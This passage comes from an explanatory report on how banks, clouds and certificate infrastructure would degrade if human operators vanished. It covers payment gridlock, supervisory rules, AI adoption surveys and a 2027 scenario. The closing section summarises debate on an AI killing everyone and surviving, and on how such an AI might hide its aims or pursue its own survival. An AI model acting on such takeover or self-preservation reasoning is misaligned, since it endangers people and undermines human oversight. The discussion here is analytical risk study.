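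In both the model and the real case, money stuck at one institution left others short. The real case was much milder, mostly because the largest American banks send payments directly to Fedwire and did not depend on this supplier, whereas the 60% estimate assumes a supplier with larger clients. Kotidis and Schreft also note that earlier estimates depended on assumptions about how banks would react and left out their continuity plans. In the published paper, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) report that large banks coped better, although their earlier version found that size made almost no difference.

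In this case the software failed, but people were available. Bank staff typed in payments and chose the most urgent ones, while Federal Reserve staff answered phones, extended hours and made loans. If the customers had also lost their payments staff, the manual routes would have been useless and the first-day loss would have been the full 0.7%.

### Two days without a bank, and five years of losses

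The British government's National Risk Register lists serious dangers the country should prepare for. The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank* describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which a technical fault stops a major bank's critical systems and leaves a partial outage for two days. Customers cannot see their balances, make payments or withdraw cash. Government services are disrupted for several hours, and some customers have trouble for weeks while staff clear the backlog. People with only one bank account are affected most.

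The scenario's main outage lasts two days, which is short for a worst case. The failures at the RBS group in 2012 and TSB in 2018 both lasted far longer. Those outages were partial, whereas the scenario begins with a complete stop, but a planner who expected the main outage to end in two days would still have been badly unprepared for either.

In October 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world. They estimated the cost at $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, which is less than 1% of world output in that time. The figure is a weighted average of three levels of severity. It depends on assumptions about how long the disruption lasts and how many businesses it reaches, and no real event has tested them.

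These models and scenarios all begin with an attack or a technical fault, not with missing staff, and most assume that people are repairing the damage. The calculations by Eisenbach and colleagues can be reused for a bank that has lost its operators, because the effect on other banks is the same whatever stopped the payments. They cannot show how likely a bank is to lose its operators, or how many days would pass before its automation broke down. The five-day version is the closest match, since a bank without operators would be unlikely to recover overnight.

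### What supervisors require

A British bank setting its impact tolerances might decide that customers can go without cash machines for one day at most. It then has to test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their limits in such scenarios.

These rules come closer to addressing the loss of operators than the scenarios above. Firms must record the people a service needs, along with its technology, buildings and information, and the FCA lists the loss of key people among the situations to consider in testing. A thorough test would show whether the authorised staff are the only ones who know how to send a payment by hand. But each firm chooses and runs its own tests, so a firm that plans to use contractors may not know that its competitors plan to use the same ones.

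The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to report major IT incidents, test their continuity plans at least once a year, keep a register of their IT suppliers and plan how they would leave a supplier of critical services. An exit plan is useful only if there is time to carry it out, and the customers in Kotidis and Schreft's study could not have moved to another supplier during the outage.

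The UK and the EU now also oversee suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury names the suppliers that are critical to finance, and regulators can set rules for them and demand information, as they did after Google's London outage. Under DORA, European supervisors can request documents, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

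Supervisors could use these powers to ask a cloud provider questions that public outage reports leave open, such as how many people can repair its control plane, how many such people have left, and how long a new team would need to take over. The answers would show which services depend on very few people, although no such rule can replace engineers who have left.

### How well firms understand the AI they use

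In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, named four weaknesses that AI could worsen: firms' dependence on too few suppliers, markets moving together, cyberattacks, and poor models, data and oversight. Only the last is close to a loss of human skill.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that AI agents in payments and trading could increase pressure on liquidity if many of them respond to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In the circle of three banks, this would mean that agents at B and C both kept their cash at the first sign of trouble. Staff at the affected banks did the opposite in the real outage and sent the largest payments first. A bank could instruct its agents to do the same, but someone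 would have to think of that beforehand.

The Bank also said that recent outages at Microsoft and Google showed why financial firms should avoid relying on one provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that as AI systems improve, the challenge is to make sure that "society retains the capacity to govern them" (LBC, *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*).

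The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. According to Tech Monitor, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it partly. Firms understood systems from outside suppliers least. Yet 84% had a person or team accountable for AI, so many firms had made somebody responsible for systems that the firm did not fully understand.

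Firms judged their own understanding, so their answers are probably too optimistic. AccComp's accountants would probably have sounded just as confident before they lost their program. A more useful question would be whether staff could do the work, or repair the system, if the AI stopped.

In the fourth survey, published in October 2026, 86% of 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in the earlier survey. The two surveys covered different groups of firms, so part of the rise may come from who answered. Of the 105 respondents that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This is mildly reassuring because people who still carry out decisions get some practice, although approval fatigue may still set in.

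Supervisors are beginning to add AI to their existing rules. In the United States, the OCC released a framework in autumn 2026 for supervising how banks use AI, as FedScoop reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. In Britain, the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for their failure. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500.

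Outage counts mostly leave out faults that somebody caught in time. Near-miss reports could fill part of this gap, but each would have to record whether a person stepped in, what that person knew that was not built into the software, and how many colleagues could have done the same.

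## A scenario of complete operator loss

In the scenario below, unlike in supervisors' scenarios, hardly anybody repairs the damage. It is an extrapolation, since no such loss has ever happened, and it describes decline through neglect, with no attackers.

In this scenario, nearly all operators stop work on Monday 1 March 2027 and do not return. The loss covers banks, cloud providers, operating systems, and the bodies that look after web certificates and the root of DNS. Everyone else keeps working, including power-station crews and fuel drivers, and customers keep paying by card. The dates below come from published time limits where these exist and are otherwise assumed.

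| Date | What happens | What would delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Running services continue, but faults that need a person stay open | Spare machines and automatic failover |
| First week | Overnight batches stop at some banks and failed payments pile up | Jobs that can restart themselves |
| Third day of any long power cut | Generators run out of fuel | A standing delivery contract |
| 9 March | Windows misses its first monthly update | Fixes already queued for release |
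| 16 April | The last 398-day web certificates expire | Automatic renewal |
| From July | Signatures for the DNS root run out | Signing further ahead |
| 17 September | The last web certificates that people renew by hand expire | Automatic renewal |
| 2032 to 2034 | Specialised chips that were new in 2027 wear out | Spare chips |

### The first day and the first week

Most customers would notice nothing on the first morning. Software would go on restarting crashed programs and steering traffic away from failed machines. During the AWS outage of October 2025, servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

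Other faults would remain. AWS's Lambda service runs customers' programs on demand. On that night in 2025, the part of Lambda that collects waiting messages failed and did not recover by itself. Engineers restored it at 4:40 a.m., more than two hours after most of Lambda was working again. In the scenario, no one would restore it and the messages would keep waiting.

Nobody can predict when such a fault will occur, but AWS's own list of seven major outages in a little over six years gives a rough rate. If outages occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 9% in the first month and 43% in the first six months. If Microsoft's and Google's clouds fail as often, the chance that at least one of the three has a major outage within six months is 82%. The true rate without operators could be lower because no staff would be making changes, or higher because small faults would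 use up the spare machines.

Banks would probably have trouble before the clouds did, because they need staff even on ordinary days. As an invented example, suppose a bank's nightly batch has 1,000 jobs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping halfway. A job would then stop on about one night in ten, and about half of such banks would have a stopped batch within a week. A bank whose jobs can restart themselves would last longer. After a stoppage, the next night's batch would start before the previous one had finished, as at Ulster Bank in 2012. Cards might keep working for a while, but with wrong balances. Payments that matched no account would be held up with no staff to resolve them, and other banks would stop receiving some of the money they expected, which could lead to the gridlock described earlier.

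Fuel matters only if the power fails. Diesel stocks vary by site, and the table assumes enough for 48 hours. Drivers are still at work in this scenario, but somebody has to order the fuel and let the lorry in. A standing contract would cover the order, although the driver would face locked doors like those that slowed Facebook's engineers in 2021. If power companies lost their crews as well, every data centre would soon depend on its generators, and fuel could become the first limit reached.

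### Certificates that expire on schedule

A web certificate lets a browser or program check that it has reached a bank's real server. When the certificate expires, browsers warn their users and many programs refuse to connect, even though the server still works. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates and set the rules with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum, which is cutting the maximum lifetime in steps. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* contain the limits in the first two columns below. The last column assumes that every certificate has the maximum lifetime and that expiry dates are spread evenly over time.

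| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Expired 30 days after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 8% |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 15% |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 30% |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 64% |

The scenario uses 17 September because a certificate issued on 1 March 2027 can last until then. Many would expire sooner. UW–Madison's staff notice *SSL/TLS Certificate* gives a 90-day limit from the end of 2026 because of its supplier's policy. Sites that depend on manual renewal would close about four times as fast if operators were lost in 2030 rather than in 2027.

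The authorities and browser makers had good reasons to shorten certificate lifetimes. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that someone else has since taken over the domain. Expiry also works reliably, whereas cancelling a certificate early does not. The four browser makers and 25 of the 30 authorities voted in favour, and the other five authorities abstained. One of the five, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, called the last cut too drastic and feared that sites without automatic renewal might give up encrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Bainbridge would probably have liked the short limits because they make a neglected service fail obviously, though they also make it fail sooner.

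The number of sites that would survive depends on how many renew their certificates automatically, which the available figures measure only indirectly. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority built around automatic issuance, had issued 52% of certificates, and Google Trust Services 16%. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that 37.3% of certificates in the EU and 36.1% in the BRICS countries were long-term, and suggested that older systems without automatic renewal partly explain this. Both results are compatible with about a third of certificates needing a person to renew them. The share could be higher at banks, because large organisations favour long-term certificates. The overall share is probably falling, since Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* describes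 automation as far more common than in 2015.

Let's Encrypt alone serves more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Its software could go on renewing their certificates after 1 March. If renewals stopped that day, all the certificates would expire by about 10 May, because those issued before 10 February could last 90 days and *Upcoming Changes to Let's Encrypt Certificates* sets the default at 64 days from that date in 2027.

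Automatic renewal also requires the authority to check that the applicant controls the domain, and the authority can reuse an old check only for a limited time. The forum is cutting that period from 398 days to 10, and Let's Encrypt is cutting its own from 30 days to 7 hours by 2028. Almost every renewal will then need a fresh check, which DNS trouble could block. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) tested what hosting platforms do when a domain moves away from them. The platforms did not try to renew the certificate, and the old one stayed in place until it expired. If a bank's DNS settings changed by mistake, its renewals could stop just as quietly.

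The authorities also need people, because the forum's rules require several trusted staff to take part whenever an authority creates a new signing key. The rules set no maximum lifetime for the intermediate certificates that authorities use to sign websites' certificates, so the existing keys might serve for years. A problem could arise sooner, on 15 March 2027, two weeks into the scenario, when the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate drops from 200 days to 100. An authority that had not already prepared its software might keep issuing 200-day certificates, which browsers that enforce the limit would reject.

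Servers can keep answering after their certificates expire. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) examined computers open to the internet that were running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. Of the 21,963 that offered an encrypted connection, 9.68% were still answering with expired certificates. Banks watch their public sites more closely, so the figure is a poor guide to how many bank certificates have expired today. Servers inside a bank would also depend on internal certificates and passwords, which the forum's rules do not cover and whose expiry dates are rarely public. Expired credentials led to the Redshift failures during the AWS outage of 2025.

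### Signatures, updates and disks

The quarterly signing ceremony for the DNS root sets another limit. If the team disappeared on 1 March, after that quarter's ceremony, the existing signatures would last until about the end of June. Computers that check signatures would then reject the root's answers, while those that don't would still accept them. If ICANN had signed nine months ahead, as it did in 2020, the signatures would last until about the end of 2027. Banks that sign their own DNS records mostly leave the work to software, so their signatures would last as long as that software ran.

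Missing security updates would do little damage in a world without attackers. Many servers with the Heartbleed flaw were still running years after its discovery. The absence of attackers is the scenario's most optimistic assumption, because real attackers would have months to exploit each known flaw.

Hardware would wear out slowly. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company, reports that its hard drives failed at an annual rate of 1.36% in 2025. That rate reflects 4,317 failures in 115.6 million days of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. The rate was 1.24% in the first quarter of 2026, and 0.85% for drives of 20 terabytes or more, according to Backblaze.

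At an annual failure rate of 1.36%, a data centre with 10,000 drives loses about eleven a month. If a bank keeps three copies of a record on different drives and nobody replaces them, the chance of losing all three within a year is about 1 in 400,000, compared with about 1 in 5,400 for two copies. These odds apply only if the drives fail independently and the cooling works. Backblaze measured its drives in data centres with staff, and a broken air conditioner could ruin many drives at once. Cloud software also copies data from a failed drive onto spare ones, which would postpone losses until the spare space ran out.

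### Would systems be calmer with nobody changing them?

People's changes start some outages, as at Facebook and CrowdStrike, and those outages would not happen without operators. Upgrades were the most common known cause of outages in Gunawi and colleagues' count. So the number of new faults could easily fall in March 2027.

Total downtime would still rise quickly, because each remaining fault would last. Suppose that repairs normally take four hours and that half of all faults disappear along with the operators. A fault that began at a random moment has lasted, on average, half the time since the operators left. The average service therefore breaks even after twice the usual repair time, divided by the share of faults that remain:

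2 × 4 hours ÷ 0.5 = 16 hours

After that, the service has lost more time than it would have lost with operators. If nine faults in ten disappeared, the advantage would last 80 hours. Many faults only slow a service down, which would lengthen these periods. A calm first week would still be poor evidence that a company could manage without its staff.

Automation would also keep making changes, and it set off the AWS outage of October 2025 without any change by a person. AWS's engineers responded by imposing a freeze by hand. Companies could prepare for an absence of operators by building a freeze that starts automatically when no operator has logged in for, say, a day. It would stop optional changes but would have to leave certificate renewal running.

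### Losing 30%, 70% or nearly everyone

Partial losses are far more likely than the scenario. Suppose a firm has 200 systems. Eight people know each of 150 of them, and only two know each of the other 50. If people leave at random, the firm ends up like this:

| Operators lost | Left in a team of eight, on average | Systems that nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | 4 or 5 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 33 |
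| 95% | 0.4 | 145 |

A firm that loses 30% of its operators has mostly a staffing problem. It could freeze changes, keep fewer people on call and train replacements in three to nine months, the time most of Google's teams expect training to take. At 70%, it would have to decide which of the 33 orphaned systems to rebuild or switch off, and two or three people cannot cover every night for long. Twitter stayed online after losing an even larger share of its staff, though it broke more often for a time. At 95%, the firm depends on outsiders, and there may be nobody to hire if its rivals have lost their operators too.

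The number of orphaned systems depends on which staff leave as well as how many. Fifty of these systems have two experts each, so two resignations could orphan one of them. A firm that lost 70% of its staff but kept one expert for every system would orphan none.

Recovery time depends on which knowledge is left. Recovery can be quick if people who know the procedure survive and only access is missing. ICANN needed a few weeks to replace absent key holders who were willing to send in their keys. Google's new California team, taught by experienced colleagues, took over three services in about three months. AccComp's accountants had only tax law, a manual and old results, and they needed more than a year to relearn one task. Naur would expect the slowest recovery for a program whose design nobody understands, and he would advise rewriting it. A firm planning for a large loss should therefore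 protect access first, then the record of where processing stopped, because even an expert cannot start without them.

### Could AI keep the systems running?

Writers on AI risk have considered a more extreme case, in which every human dies and AI systems have to maintain everything they depend on. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely after such an event. It would need machines to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz and make chips. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She says today's systems clearly lack the abilities it would need.

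The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need humans for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he puts the chance that AI stops needing them within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years. He argues that robots are costly, break down often and handle objects clumsily, and that industry depends on tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know settings and faults that nobody has written down.

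Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, because chip plants cannot keep up with demand. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

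In a post, AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself, because power stations need crews and the specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years. An AI might learn the necessary skills by itself, but the group says it would have to test them first or risk its survival on untried abilities. It adds that people would spot an AI running its own chip plant much more easily than an AI hiding its aims. A reader replied that the post overstates the difficulty because its author did not look for partial solutions as an AI that wanted to survive would, though neither side has evidence from tests.

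The disagreement about chip plants matters little to banks and clouds in the first few years, because in the 2027 scenario the power stations still have their crews and chips bought that year would last until at least 2032. AI operators would have to do the missing engineers' work, restarting batches, clearing backlogs and installing fixes. In the most demanding repair test described earlier, the best agent succeeded 64% of the time, working on well-documented systems with its own connection intact. RCR Wireless' *How close are AI-based self-healing networks to a reality?* reports that networks needing no human help are still years from real use, partly because the AI models need regular maintenance.

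Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also describes a smaller test that companies could adapt. She would call AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. For operations, the equivalent question is how much downtime would increase if every on-call engineer left. A cloud provider could estimate this by running a copy of a service with real faults and no human help for a month, then for three months, and recording which faults the agents never cleared.
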